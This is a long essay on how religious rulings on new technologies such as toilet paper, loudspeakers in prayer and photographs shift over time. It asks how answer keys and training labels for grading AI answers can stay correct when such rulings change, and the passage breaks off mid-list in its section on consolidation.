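# When religious rulings on new technology change: grading AI answers and keeping training labels correct over time

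## Rulings on new technology and how an AI's answer is marked

When a new device or practice comes into use, religious people ask whether their law allows it. The founding texts usually don't address it, as the Qur'an doesn't address electricity or the Talmud telephones, so scholars have to work out an answer. Scholars of the same religion often disagree. Over the following decades, one view may win out, an authority may withdraw its first ruling, or the two sides may get used to their disagreement. People now ask AI systems the same questions. Companies train those systems partly on stored answers, and testers grade them against stored answers, so it matters what happens when jurists change their rulings but nobody updates the stored answers.

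### How a jurist reaches a ruling

A ruling is a verdict on whether an act is allowed, required or forbidden. In Islamic law, a fatwa is a ruling that a scholar, called a mufti, gives in answer to someone's question. It is an opinion, and the person who asked for it may choose whether to follow it. *Bottom-up fatwas*, Wafy's review of the historian Leor Halevi's book on Islamic law and modern goods, opens with the complaint that journalists have made the word sound like a death threat.

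Many fatwas take little work because the answer is already in the law books. Where the texts do not settle the matter, a qualified jurist has to reason his own way to a ruling, which is called ijtihad in Arabic. For a new technology, the jurist usually (somewhat simplified) looks for the nearest case that the older law covers, finds out what the technology does, and then decides whether the old rule applies to it.

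Toilet paper is a good example because hardly anyone still objects to it. Muhammad Rashid Rida, a Syrian journalist and reformer living in Egypt, answered readers' questions in his journal *al-Manar* from 1903 until he died in 1935. Wafy puts the total at 1,060 fatwas. In one that was controversial at the time, Rida allowed Muslims to use toilet paper.

A Muslim has to clean himself after relieving himself before he can pray. The old books discuss doing this with water or with stones, because Muhammad is reported to have told his followers to use at least three stones and to avoid dung and bone. The stone is therefore the obvious known case to compare with toilet paper. Most jurists long ago took the stone to stand for any clean, dry solid that removes the filth, though a minority kept to stones. The remaining question is the factual one of whether toilet paper removes the filth. It does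 so better than a stone, so the old rule carries over and the paper is allowed.

But paper is also a candidate for the nearest case. Several older jurists objected to wiping with paper because people write sacred knowledge on it and it deserves respect. Toilet paper is therefore allowed if a jurist classes it with stones, but forbidden, or at least disliked, if he classes it with paper. Facts about the product mostly settle the question, since nobody writes on toilet paper and factories make it for one purpose. A jurist who had only heard that Europeans clean themselves with paper might forbid it in good faith, then handle a roll and change his ruling while keeping the same principles.

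That is the textbook reasoning, but Rida's own reason, as Wafy gives it, was broader. He held that Islam places only reasonable, moderate obligations on the believer. This reason rests on the law's purpose, and it would cover many things that don't resemble a stone. Two jurists can therefore reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the difference shows only later, when the product changes or a new one appears and only one of the reasons still applies.

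Halevi, whom Wafy quotes, insists that the commodity arrives first, then ordinary people argue about it, and the expert rules last. By the time the mufti rules, people are already arguing, often about a device that few understand well and that engineers are still changing, so some of these rulings probably won't last.

### Who rules, and for whom

Rida held no official post. Wafy notes that no authority enforced his fatwas, so they were opinions that judges, rulers and private people could adopt or ignore. Most muftis at least belong to a school, a tradition of legal reasoning with its own authorities and methods. Sunni Islam has four large schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and Twelver Shi'is, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, have their own. A Hanafi mufti normally answers from Hanafi books. The Sunni schools differ on many everyday questions and generally accept these differences.

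Councils sit above the individual mufti. Many Muslim countries have a state mufti or a national council of senior scholars. There are also fiqh academies (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence), standing councils of jurists that issue collective resolutions, often after hearing doctors, economists or other experts. One of these, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, draws its members from many countries. The experts help with the factual step, because a jurist can't judge a surgical technique or a financial contract for himself the way he can judge a roll of paper.

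None of these bodies binds all Muslims. Sunni Islam has no central religious authority, and an academy's resolution carries weight mainly because of who agreed to it. A government may write a resolution into law, but it then binds people in that country by the state's authority. Twelver Shi'is come closest to having binding rulings, because each ordinary believer follows a senior jurist, though believers may choose different jurists. Anyone recording "the Islamic position" on a new device therefore has to say whose position it is.

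In Jewish law, the responsum closely resembles the fatwa. It is a rabbi's written answer to a legal question, and it has force for those who accept that rabbi's authority. By contrast, the Catholic magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and the bishops, claims to bind all Catholics, though some teachings carry more weight than others.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model is a program that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers at each step so that it predicts the next piece a little better. If the collection includes Rida's fatwa on toilet paper, an angry reply to it and a forum thread from 2015, all three affect the same numbers, and the procedure itself doesn't mark any of them as out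 of date. The model can learn that a view has lapsed only if enough of the text makes that plain.

Later training uses much less material, which developers choose more carefully. At this stage they work with labels, which are stored verdicts or preferences attached to examples, such as "this is a good answer to that question" or "of these two answers, the left one is better". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's public rulebook for its models, compares two replies to a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI marks the reply that helps with the plan as compliant and the one that starts by raising the ethics of the business as a violation. OpenAI published this pair to explain a principle to readers, but a preference label in a training set takes the same form.

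People used to write most labels by hand, but models now produce many of them from written principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to make synthetic data and to rank responses. This is efficient, but it means one sentence in a document can shape a very large number of labels. If that sentence is wrong or out of date, the labels that depend on it are likely to share the error.

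A tester then writes questions, each with a reference answer that a grader uses to mark the model's output. A few lines of code can mark multiple-choice answers, while a person or a second model reads free-text answers and decides whether they agree with the reference. For example, if the question is "In the Hanafi school, may someone clean himself with toilet paper?" and the reference is "Yes, though water is better," a model that answers "No, because paper deserves respect" gets no mark, however good its argument. Researchers have built benchmarks of Islamic law in roughly this way.

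### Grading within a framework

The grader of such a question could be a Hanafi, a Catholic, an atheist or a piece of software. A practical solution is for the grader to check the answer against what a named school holds, without judging whether the school is right. This is called grading within a framework, where a framework is the school, council or community in which people ask and answer the question. For example, an atheist and a Hanafi can look up the ruling on toilet paper in the same Hanafi books and agree on the mark.

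Grading within a framework tests a modest claim that somebody can check, which is whether an answer accurately reports what a religious school holds. A believer may object that a mufti tries to say what God requires, and that this grade checks only a report of what people think. The objection is fair, but grading answers on what God requires would be worse. The marker would have to decide which religion, and which school within it, is right about God's will, so the grade would measure agreement with the marker. A model could score highly within a framework and still not make a good mufti, because the score shows only that it can state the school's position accurately.

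Marking an AI's answer also raises practical problems. A school of religious law may contain two respectable positions, and a marker whose key lists only one will mark a correct answer wrong, so the reference answer should record both. People also ask questions like "Is toilet paper allowed?" without naming a framework, and a marker who silently assumes his own school is marking a different question. Even when the question names a school, its medieval manual and a living mufti of that school can disagree, so whoever writes the key has to decide which counts.

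### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents bear on answers of this kind, Anthropic's more directly. In its rules on honesty, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that the company's model, Claude, does not deceive anyone when it answers accurately "within a framework whose presumption is clear from context". In Anthropic's example, a user asks what a tarot card means, and Claude can explain it without going into whether tarot predicts anything. The user can always ask about that directly. The web edition, as it stood in June 2026, has the same passage word for word.

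The passage's wording covers a question about Hanafi law as much as one about tarot, but the permission it gives is limited. Anthropic wants more care where an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine, and treats that care as a matter of avoiding harm rather than of honesty. That caution would apply more to a ruling on a medical procedure than to one on toilet paper. The same section also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. So "scholars differ, ask your imam" is a poor answer when the school in question has a settled view, though it is a fair start when the school has not settled the matter.

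The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec*, acknowledges that its default behaviours will not work for all users and contexts, and it lets users and developers override many of them. According to OpenAI's March 2026 post, users can steer a model's point of view within safety limits, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI wants anyone seeking a different factual stance to spell it out, so that the shift stays visible.

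The two approaches should give the same result when a question names its school. "What does the Hanafi school hold on toilet paper?" is a factual question about a school's position, so an objective answer needs no override. The results could differ when the framework is only implied. Suppose a user mentions her prayers and then asks whether she may use toilet paper. Her presumption is fairly clear from context, which is Anthropic's test, but she hasn't instructed the model to answer from within Islamic law. Under OpenAI's rule, it would be safer to attribute the view ("most Muslim jurists allow it") than to assert it. The two answers differ by a few words, and a grader should probably accept both. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also list an August 18, 2026 update to the Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Many outsiders would call the premises of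 religious questions unsupported, so the scope of this clarification matters here, but the notes describe it in a single clause without an example.

Anthropic requires the answer to be accurate within the framework, but the passage doesn't specify a date for judging accuracy. This matters for law, though hardly for tarot, and OpenAI has already had a mild form of the problem with its own rules. The OpenAI notes list updates to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec, and newer models do better on them. OpenAI regards most of that improvement as real but acknowledges that a small part comes from testing older models against more recent policies, so an older model can lose marks for breaking a rule written after it was trained.

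Religious frameworks usually change more slowly than a company's rulebook, and when they do change, nobody notifies the people who maintain the answer keys. Each reference answer reflects the rulings that stood on the day it was written. If the school or council changes its position a year later and nobody revises the key, a model loses the mark for giving the new position and earns it for repeating the old one. How far a framework changes, and whether all of it changes, varies a great deal, as the Islamic rulings on loudspeakers in prayer, photography, organ donation and conventional mortgages show.

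## What it means for an answer to be correct at a date

Anthropic's published test is whether an answer is accurate within a framework, and the accuracy of an answer about a religious council's position depends on the year. An invented case is useful here because it avoids arguments about what actually happened.

Suppose a company sells a prayer mat that cleans itself with a spray. A Muslim's place of prayer has to be free of certain unclean substances, including pig fat. In 1955 a council of jurists allows the mat. In 1957 a laboratory reports pig fat in the spray, and in 1960 the council forbids the mat for that reason alone. In 1980 a better test finds only plant oil, and it turns out that the first laboratory had mixed up its samples. Nobody has any other objection to the mat, but the council is slow to react and doesn't allow it again until 1990.

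### The definition and its dates

V(Q, F, t) is the position or positions that framework F accepts on question Q at time t. Under time-indexed correctness, an answer to Q is correct for framework F, question date t and grading date g if it states V(Q, F, t), judged on the records available on g. With the council as the framework, V is "allowed" in 1958, "forbidden" in 1970 and "allowed" in 2026, so "forbidden" is correct only for the 1970 question date. If the council were split, V would contain two positions, and a full answer would give both.

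The question date is the time the question is about, which may be long before anyone asks it. The grading date is the day the grader marks the answer. It matters partly because records improve. For example, an archive might show that the council had quietly dropped its ban in 1988. The ruling date is when the council issued a ruling. The grader uses it only to work out V, by finding the latest ruling issued on or before the question date and still in force then, so it isn't part of the definition.

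These dates are easy to mix up. A key-writer who wants the council's position in 2020 might find the famous ban of 1960 and write down "forbidden". He has used a ruling date as the question date, so a model that correctly answers "allowed" is marked wrong. A grader uses the grading date as the question date if she rejects "forbidden" as the answer to "What did the council hold in 1970?" because the council allows the mat today. Or a user asks whether the council had good grounds for its ban in 1960, and the model says yes, since a laboratory had reported pig fat. A grader marks this wrong because of the 1980 test, which no jurist in 1960 could have read. That grader has judged the ruling by what people know on the grading date instead of what they knew on the ruling date.

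Old answer keys cause similar trouble. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined ordinary factual questions whose answers change over time and found that 24% to 64% of them, depending on the benchmark, had out-of-date reference answers by July 19, 2025. These answers seemed to penalize the newer models in the comparison more, since those models gave the up-to-date answer more often. Religious rulings probably go out of date more slowly than such facts, but a stale ruling is harder to spot.

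### Four things "correct" can mean

Under this definition, an answer is correct if it accurately reports what the council held on the question date. A grader can check this fairly easily, but people also mean other things when they call a ruling correct.

People often call an answer correct when it matches the current verdict, which is the position the council holds on the grading date, or V(Q, F, g) in the notation above. A believer who wants to know whether she may pray on the mat tonight needs the current verdict and has little use for the one from 1970. When she asks about the present and the grader marks the answer the same day, an accurate report matches the current verdict.

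A historian who calls a ruling correct might instead mean that the jurist reasoned soundly from what people knew at the time. The 1960 ban was correct in this sense, since the council applied an accepted rule to the only laboratory report available. This sense of correctness differs from truth, as the philosopher John MacFarlane (2005) noted in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*. If the evidence someone has patiently gathered points overwhelmingly to one conclusion, it would in one sense be incorrect for her to believe the opposite, even if the opposite is true.

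Finally, a believer may mean that it is the true ruling, the one God's law really contains, if there is one. The spray on the mat never contained pig fat, so the true ruling may simply be that the mat was allowed. But what someone ought to do may also depend on what people know. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) imagines a parent who has bought three rubber ducks and then learns that one in a hundred from that factory leaks toxic chemicals. The three ducks are very probably safe, and someone who knew all the facts would probably say to keep them, but the parent should still throw them out. If religious duty works like that, the true ruling in 1970 may have been to avoid the mat, and it would be hard to separate from sound reasoning. The table below assumes, for simplicity, that the true ruling depends on what the spray really contained.

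A mufti who follows the council might say "The mat is forbidden" in 1958, 1970 or 1985, each time about that year and because of the pig fat. One grader might mark the statement in 1986 and another in 2026.

| Said in | Marked in | Accurate report | Current verdict | Sound reasoning | True ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1986 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1958 | 2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
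| 1970 | 1986 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1970 | 2026 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1985 | 1986 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1985 | 2026 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

No two rows have the same marks. The mufti of 1958 had read the laboratory report and was two years ahead of his council, so he reasoned well but misreported its position. The mufti of 1985 reported the position accurately but reasoned badly, because the new test had been available for five years. If the mufti had said "The mat is allowed" in 1970, the grader of 1986 would have marked him right on the true ruling and wrong on everything else. So an answer can meet any one of these standards and fail any other.

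### MacFarlane's two contexts

The marks for an accurate report and for sound reasoning depend on the year in which the mufti speaks, not on who marks him or when. The mark for the current verdict depends only on the year of marking. MacFarlane describes this difference using two contexts. The context of use is the situation in which someone uses a sentence, and the context of assessment is the situation in which someone judges that use. A sentence is use-sensitive if its truth can change with the context of use while the context of assessment stays fixed. It is assessment-sensitive if its truth can change with the context of assessment while the context of use stays fixed.

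Use-sensitivity is ordinary, since whether "I am hungry" is true depends on who says it and when. Assessment sensitivity is stranger. MacFarlane explains it with a boy called Joey, who loves fish sticks at ten and says they are tasty, but no longer likes them at twenty. On one theory, the remark's truth depends on Joey's taste at ten, so he doesn't have to take it back. On MacFarlane's theory, Joey at twenty judges the remark by his current taste, finds it false and has to retract it.

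Someone can take back a claim without having been at fault for making it. In another of MacFarlane's examples, a speaker says on good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, then withdraws the remark when she hears that he has broken his leg. She was still reasonable to make it. Likewise, the council can withdraw its ban, and the owner of an answer key can withdraw the label "forbidden", without accusing the mufti of 1970 of carelessness.

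MacFarlane also shows where the two theories about Joey differ in practice. He draws a grid with a row for each time someone might make the remark and a column for each time someone might judge it. The theories can disagree only in cells where the two times differ. So if a model answers a question about the present and the grader marks it the same day, the result can't show whether the grader was checking for an accurate report or for the current verdict. The difference shows up only in stored answers, such as training labels, that someone marks or reuses later.

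MacFarlane invents a word, "noy", which works like "now" except that it picks out the time of assessment. A benchmark question such as "Does the council allow the mat now?" can be read either way. If "now" means the day the question was written, the answer key stays right indefinitely. If the grader reads it as "noy", somebody has to check the key before every use. According to MacFarlane, nothing in the original sentence fixes one proper context from which to judge it. Whoever runs the test therefore has to choose one, and the choice depends on what the grade is for.

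A grader in 2026 who goes by the current verdict can't mark both the ban of 1960 and the permission of 1990 right. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, discusses a similar problem, in which two men disagree about whether stewed rhubarb is delicious. An onlooker who judges both remarks by her own taste can't say that neither man is mistaken, though she can if she judges each man by his own. The grader could likewise mark both rulings right if she judged each by the standards of its own year. But her marks would then depend only on the context of use, here the year of the ruling, and would no longer be assessment-sensitive.

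### Where the fit with rulings is loose

Joey judges his old remark by his own taste. A grader working within a framework checks statements like "The council forbade the mat in 1970", which are ordinary history and stay true no matter who assesses them. She needs no view of her own on prayer mats, and she never asserts that the mat is forbidden. If MacFarlane's theory applies at all, it applies to the mufti's own sentence.

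Kristan and Vignolo (2017), in *Assessment Sensitivity in Legal Discourse*, extend the theory to state law. They start from the view, which many legal theorists accept at least for hard cases, that the final decision-maker's reading of a text creates the legal norm. In their example, two officers at different gates enforce a ban on vehicles in a park. One counts roller-skates as vehicles and the other doesn't, and both decisions can be legally correct. Many muftis would say this doesn't describe their work, because they aim to discover what God requires, not to create it. Sunni Islam also has no final judge whose reading could settle the matter for everyone.

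Their discussion of overruling applies better here. In Lawrence v. Texas (2003), the US Supreme Court overruled its 1986 decision in Bowers v. Hardwick and said that Bowers "was not correct when it was decided". In Scoppola v. Italy, the European Court of Human Rights changed its reading of a rule on lighter criminal penalties without criticising its earlier decision. A religious council could do either. Suppose the council says in 1990 that its ban on the mat never had any force. For an accurate report, V for 1970 hasn't changed, because the council did hold the ban that year. Kristan and Vignolo point out that even Bowers still stands as the final ruling in its own case.

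Philosophers also dispute the theory. Marques argues in *Relative Correctness* that nobody can make sense of the commitments speakers would take on by using assessment-sensitive sentences. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019) argue in *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation* that the theory refutes itself when applied to statements about the future, the case MacFarlane took up in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*. Graders can mostly stay out of this dispute, because they don't need a theory of truth to record when somebody gave an answer and when somebody marked it.

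### What "as of" wording settles

The simplest fix is to put the date in the answer. "As of 1970, the council forbade the mat" is right in both 1986 and 2026. MacFarlane draws a similar distinction for taste. The truth of "tasty" can depend on who is assessing it, while the truth of "tasty to me" doesn't, because "to me" fixes whose taste counts. He adds that people take the two to mean the same thing because a speaker may properly say one exactly when she may say the other. "Forbidden" and "forbidden as of today" are equally easy to confuse on the day someone writes an answer key, so the writer leaves out the date.

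Adding the date removes the clash between an accurate report and the current verdict, because the grader no longer has to guess which one the answer was meant to give. It doesn't remove the other clashes. "As of 1985, the council forbade the mat" is an accurate report, but the date doesn't show that the council should already have dropped that position. The dated answer also leaves open what the true ruling was, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the mat is allowed tonight.

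"As of" is also ambiguous. "As of 1960, the council forbids the mat" can mean that the ban began in 1960 or that it was in force in 1960, so it again confuses the ruling date with the question date. "As of 1990, states could constitutionally ban sodomy" is true as a report of the US Supreme Court's position that year, but false according to the same Court's later decision in Lawrence. It is clearer to write who held what and between which dates, as in "The council forbade the mat from 1960 to 1990 and has allowed it since."

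Writing that sentence requires the old position and its dates, which a system may not have kept. MacFarlane compares two ways a computer could store claims about who knows what. It could keep each claim with the standard used to make it, or recheck every claim against today's standard and delete the ones that fail. He prefers deletion because it takes less memory and because only today's standard matters for his purpose. Deletion would be a poor choice for rulings if users ask about the past, since a system that deleted "forbidden" in 1990 couldn't report what the council held in 1970.

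Models are also worse at dates than at answers. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on facts that change, and scored each reply both on the answer alone and on the answer and its date together. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, scores fell by 21.7% on average when the date had to be right too. A grader who requires a date therefore has to decide how to mark a reply like "allowed since 1985" when the verdict is right but the year is wrong.

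## Reversal: the loudspeaker in prayer

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal happens when the authority that gave a ruling, or its recognised successor, withdraws or replaces the ruling. The council in the prayer-mat example reversed itself twice, in 1960 and in 1990.

Other changes are easy to mistake for a reversal. If the council had kept its ban but announced that it applied only to mats sold with the spray, it would have narrowed the rule. If it had let a bedridden patient use a sprayed mat because he couldn't clean one by hand, it would have made an exception. Its objection to the spray would still hold, but his need would outweigh it. If people had stopped asking about the mat and bought it anyway, the ban would have fallen into disuse, but a mufti could still cite it because nobody had withdrawn it.

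One can check for a reversal by asking the authority the original question again, about the same act in the same circumstances. The answer changes after a reversal, but after a narrowing or an exception it stays the same in the ordinary case. After disuse, the authority may have nothing new to say. The check works best on one verdict at a time, because a fatwa often contains several, and a mufti may reverse one and keep the rest. South Asian rulings on the loudspeaker show why each verdict should be checked separately.

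### The ban of 1938

When Muslims pray together, an imam stands in front and the others follow his movements. He calls out "God is great" at the start, when the worshippers join the prayer, and again at most changes of posture. In a large mosque the back rows can't hear him, so a worshipper nearer the front repeats the calls aloud. By the 1930s people were asking whether a loudspeaker could do this job.

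Many of them asked the muftis of Deoband, a seminary in northern India founded soon after 1857 that holds strictly to the Hanafi school. *Trends in the Interpretation of Islamic Law* (Mas'üd, 1969) gives the best account of the answers and draws on the seminary's own collections of fatwas. Two of its muftis, Ashraf Ali Thanvi (1863–1943) and Muhammad Shafi, received so many questions about the loudspeaker that in 1938 they issued a twenty-six-page fatwa. Shafi summarised it in a shorter fatwa about a mosque in Agra.

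Deoband's muftis condemned new practices as illegitimate innovations only when people performed them as religious duties, and Mas'üd found that they didn't condemn the inventions he studied on this ground. Their objection to the loudspeaker was therefore not that it was new, and Shafi judged each use of it separately. He allowed it for ordinary speeches, provided it didn't lead to mere amusement. He required preachers to refrain from using it for the sermon, though a sermon given through a loudspeaker still counted. He ruled it unlawful in congregational prayer and held that anyone who joined the prayer on hearing the first call from the loudspeaker had not validly prayed.

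The argument for that last verdict has four premises. Shafi takes the first for granted and states the others.

1. A worshipper must follow the imam, either on the imam's own call or on the call of someone who relays it.
2. Whoever relays the call must be taking part in the prayer.
3. A loudspeaker doesn't take part in the prayer.
4. The sound that comes out of it is an imitation of the imam's voice, as with a gramophone, and not the voice itself.

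So a worshipper who joins the prayer at the sound of the loudspeaker is joining at an outsider's call. Only the premise about the sound concerns engineering, and Shafi says Thanvi diligently checked it with scientists and the device's inventors.

Deoband's first mufti, Rashid Ahmad Gangohi, had already worried about relayed messages. He refused to rely on a telegram reporting the new moon that begins or ends the Ramadan fast, because the sender might have used another man's name and nobody could vouch for the clerks at either end.

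Shafi also had two objections that didn't depend on how the loudspeaker works. He thought using machines to bring the sermon to every listener was a kind of excess in religion, and he pointed out that earlier Muslims had never arranged for the whole audience to hear it.

### What Shafi changed

A simpler version of the story circulates online. Cheema writes in *Why Loudspeakers Were Once Declared Haram in Islam* that Thanvi forbade the loudspeaker in February 1928, when he knew little about it, and confirmed the ban that May. He then consulted a science professor at Aligarh and a science graduate at a high school in Bhopal, who explained that the device only amplifies sound. In March 1938 he allowed it for sermons but still advised against it in prayer. After Thanvi's death, experts at Radio Pakistan told Shafi the same thing about the device, and in 1953 Shafi declared it permissible in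 prayer.

Parts of this account are doubtful. The Islamic and Western dates agree, and 1938 was certainly the year of a major ruling. But Mas'üd, who quotes Shafi's summary of that ruling at length, says it declared prayer with a loudspeaker void, which is much stronger than advising against the device. According to the summary, preachers should also refrain from using the loudspeaker in sermons, whereas Cheema says Thanvi allowed it. The accounts also differ on the expert advice, since the experts in Shafi's summary said that the sound was an imitation. Thanvi may have heard from several experts who disagreed, but where the two accounts conflict, the quoted fatwa is the better evidence. Mas'üd's treatment of the loudspeaker begins with 1938, so it neither confirms nor rules out an earlier ban in 1928.

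The account of Shafi's later ruling is also wrong on an important point. Darulifta Azaadville's *Use of A Microphone in Salaah*, an answer from the fatwa office of a South African seminary, quotes the conclusion of his Urdu book on modern devices. Shafi writes that the loudspeaker does a good deal of harm in prayer, so people should avoid it and arrange human repeaters in the simple way of the Prophet's practice. If a congregation has used a loudspeaker anyway, he says, the prayer is not void and nobody has to repeat it. He adds that those who do use one must at least keep a full set of human repeaters, because some scholars still consider such a prayer void. *Troubling Technology* (Mian, 2017), a close study of Shafi's treatise, likewise reports that he first held that such a prayer didn't count, and later that it did, although the worshippers should have avoided the device.

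Shafi therefore reversed his verdict on whether the prayer is valid, but only softened his verdict on using the loudspeaker, from "unlawful" to "avoid". An imam who had obeyed the first ruling could carry on as before. An answer key based on Cheema's account would list Shafi as permitting the loudspeaker in prayer, so a model that gave his actual position would lose marks.

The date of Shafi's change of mind is less certain than its content. Darul Uloom TT's *Use of the microphone in Salaat*, from a seminary in Trinidad, also mentions 1953, but as roughly the time when the device became common and scholars began to give conflicting verdicts on it. That is too late for the start of the dispute, given the fatwa of 1938. The early 1950s are plausible for Shafi's change, but the exact year and the part played by Radio Pakistan rest mainly on Cheema. Thanvi died in 1943, and none of these accounts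 reports that he withdrew his verdict that the prayer is void. The answer to a question about Thanvi's view is therefore the same for any date after 1938, but a question about Shafi's view needs to specify a date.

Deoband's collections arrange fatwas by subject, not by date, so a reader who finds a ruling can't tell from its position whether a later one exists. Mas'üd's pages on the loudspeaker set out the ban in full, and someone copying a verdict from them would write "void". But he submitted those pages in 1969, some sixteen years after Shafi is supposed to have dropped the ban.

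### Whether only the facts changed

Cheema and Darul Uloom TT both attribute the change to better information. According to Darul Uloom TT, some scholars first relied on technologists who said the sound was not the imam's voice, while others relied on technologists who said it was. Later research convinced everyone that it was his voice, and the scholars who had called the prayer invalid withdrew their rulings. On this account, the rules about following an imam stayed the same and only the premise about the sound changed.

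One way to test the claim is to ask whether the later ruling would still hold if the sound were a reproduction. That is a plausible way to describe it. A microphone turns the imam's voice into a varying electric current, an amplifier strengthens the current with power from another source, and the loudspeaker's cone shakes the air in the same pattern. The sound can fairly be called new, since the cone is what moves the air in the back row. But people there can also fairly be said to hear the imam, because the sound comes almost at the same moment as his words and stops when he stops. Two engineers who agree on every detail of the circuit could therefore still give a mufti opposite answers about whether it is the imam's voice.

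According to Cheema, Radio Pakistan advised that a loudspeaker amplifies sound without recording it. This doesn't settle the question either. It rules out the comparison with a gramophone, which can play a man's voice when he is absent or dead, but a sound can be a reproduction without being recorded. Shafi's original argument required only that the sound was not the imam's own.

Some later fatwas clearly do depend on the premise that the sound is the speaker's own voice. One from about 2010 on IslamQA, a website that collects fatwas, says that experts have found the microphone's sound to be the speaker's exact voice, and "hence" it is right to pray behind an imam who uses one. Darul Uloom TT quotes muftis of the Haqqaniya seminary in Pakistan who reason the same way. If the sound turned out to be a reproduction, these rulings would lose their stated reason.

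Shafi's own ruling would probably stand. *Troubling Technology* acknowledges that new science or the public good seems to have changed his mind, but argues that the revised fatwa rested on casuistry, the Hanafi practice of reasoning from one particular case to another. In this account, Shafi renewed his commitment to his school's methods at a time when scientific knowledge and competition from other schools were weakening them. This is one historian's interpretation, though it fits what Mas'üd found in the earlier fatwas, where jurists also reasoned by analogy with cases in the older books. If it is right, Shafi kept his method but changed his view of which cases the loudspeaker resembled.

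To rule that the prayer is valid even when the sound is a reproduction, he would have had to exempt at least machines from the rule that whoever relays the call must be taking part in the prayer. A Hanafi could defend this by saying that the rule is there to stop worshippers taking orders from an outsider, who can call out whatever he likes, while a loudspeaker makes a sound only when the imam does. An objector could answer that the old books require a participant and make no exception for tools. Engineers can't settle this dispute because it is about the purpose of the rule.

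So "only the facts changed" fairly describes some Deobandi rulings but probably describes Shafi's poorly. The difference would matter for related devices, such as a wireless earpiece for deaf worshippers that rebuilds the imam's voice digitally. A mufti who permits loudspeakers because they carry the imam's exact voice might reject the earpiece, while one who has relaxed the rule about relays could accept it.

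### Who still avoids the loudspeaker

Most opposition to loudspeakers in South Asian mosques today concerns noise, and much of it is about the call to prayer, which goes out to the neighbourhood before the prayer begins. Naveeda Khan opens *The Acoustics of Muslim Striving* (2011), her article on loudspeakers in Pakistan, with a novel in which an old woman in Lahore misses hearing the call to prayer. Then she moves next to a mosque, and the loudspeaker, the "satanic instrument", makes it hard for her to say her own prayers. Using loudspeakers for the call was also disputed, and Newslaundry's *Why do Muslims recite the azan* (2017) rejects the assumption that South Asian Muslims accepted the practice from the start.

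Deobandi muftis now generally treat a loudspeaker in prayer as valid but unnecessary for a small congregation. Darul Uloom Deoband's *Is it permissible to use loudspeakers for salah that disturbs general public*, a fatwa from about 2012, says a loudspeaker is lawful when the imam's voice doesn't reach the worshippers, though it is still better not to use one. The sound should carry no further than the congregation. IslamQA's fatwa allows loudspeakers "without any dislike", but advises small gatherings not to use them because equipment failures sometimes interrupt the prayer. Darul Uloom TT prefers not to use one for a congregation of one or two rows, partly out of respect for the old disagreement.

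A South African ruling shows how the reasons for caution have changed, because it doesn't depend on whether the sound is the imam's voice. *Using a mocrophone in Salaah* (Patel, 2018) answers a questioner whose mosque had bought a sound system with an echo effect. The effect worked only if the imam stood so close to the microphone that he had to sway aside whenever he bowed. The answer tells the mosque to do without the echo and find a microphone that doesn't get in his way, since turning the face from the direction of prayer without need is strongly disliked. It also calls a microphone unwarranted where the last row can hear the imam without one.

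Stricter views survive outside Deoband. *Verdict of Shariah on the Use of the Microphone in Salaah* (Khan, 2014), reposted on a Kerala blog, is a fatwa by Akhtar Raza Khan, a leading mufti of the rival Barelvi movement, disapproving of the loudspeaker in prayer. The questioner asks him about a report that an earlier Barelvi authority went further, holding that the prayer isn't accepted if the imam deliberately speaks into a microphone to lead it. Darul Uloom TT quotes the Indian jurist Khalid Saifullah as saying that scholars today are unanimous that the microphone does no harm, yet Muslims still come to blows over it. Scholars are unanimous at most within his own circle, which does not include the Barelvis, although they are Hanafis too.

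### The microphone on the Sabbath

Orthodox Jews have also argued about the loudspeaker, but most of their rabbis still don't allow a microphone in the synagogue on the Sabbath. Jewish law forbids certain kinds of work on that day, which runs from Friday evening to Saturday night. Early amplifiers used vacuum tubes with glowing filaments, and rabbis compared heating the filament to lighting a fire. Transistors have no filament, so this objection doesn't apply to modern equipment. Most Orthodox rabbis kept the ban because they also objected that speaking into the microphone alters an electric current, that the amplified sound is out of keeping with the day, and that somebody may be tempted to adjust or repair the system. Shafi's first verdict on validity needed all of its premises, so it failed when one was lost, whereas each objection to the Sabbath microphone doesn't depend on the others.

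Knowing more about the device could also make a rabbi stricter. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a Jerusalem authority on electricity in Jewish law, studied how loudspeakers work while considering the separate question of whether a Jew can fulfil the duty to hear the scroll of Esther through one. He concluded that the listener hears a vibrating membrane, not the reader, and so does not fulfil the duty. Other rabbis disagreed, but his description of the sound is close to the one Thanvi's experts gave in 1938.

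## Consolidation: photography

Most Sunni jurists today seem to allow photographs, although many of the first to rule on them did not. Shafi could change his own verdict on the loudspeaker, but nobody had the authority to change the ruling on photographs for all of Sunni Islam. Instead, the permissive view gained ground over several decades while its opponents kept teaching theirs. This is consolidation, the process by which one of several early positions becomes dominant in a framework, and for photography it is far along but incomplete.

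### Signs that an opinion has consolidated

Nobody polls jurists, so anyone who claims that an opinion dominates needs evidence that an outsider can check. Four signs are worth looking for:

- Several councils have passed resolutions in favour of the same position.
- Teaching texts give that position as the rule.
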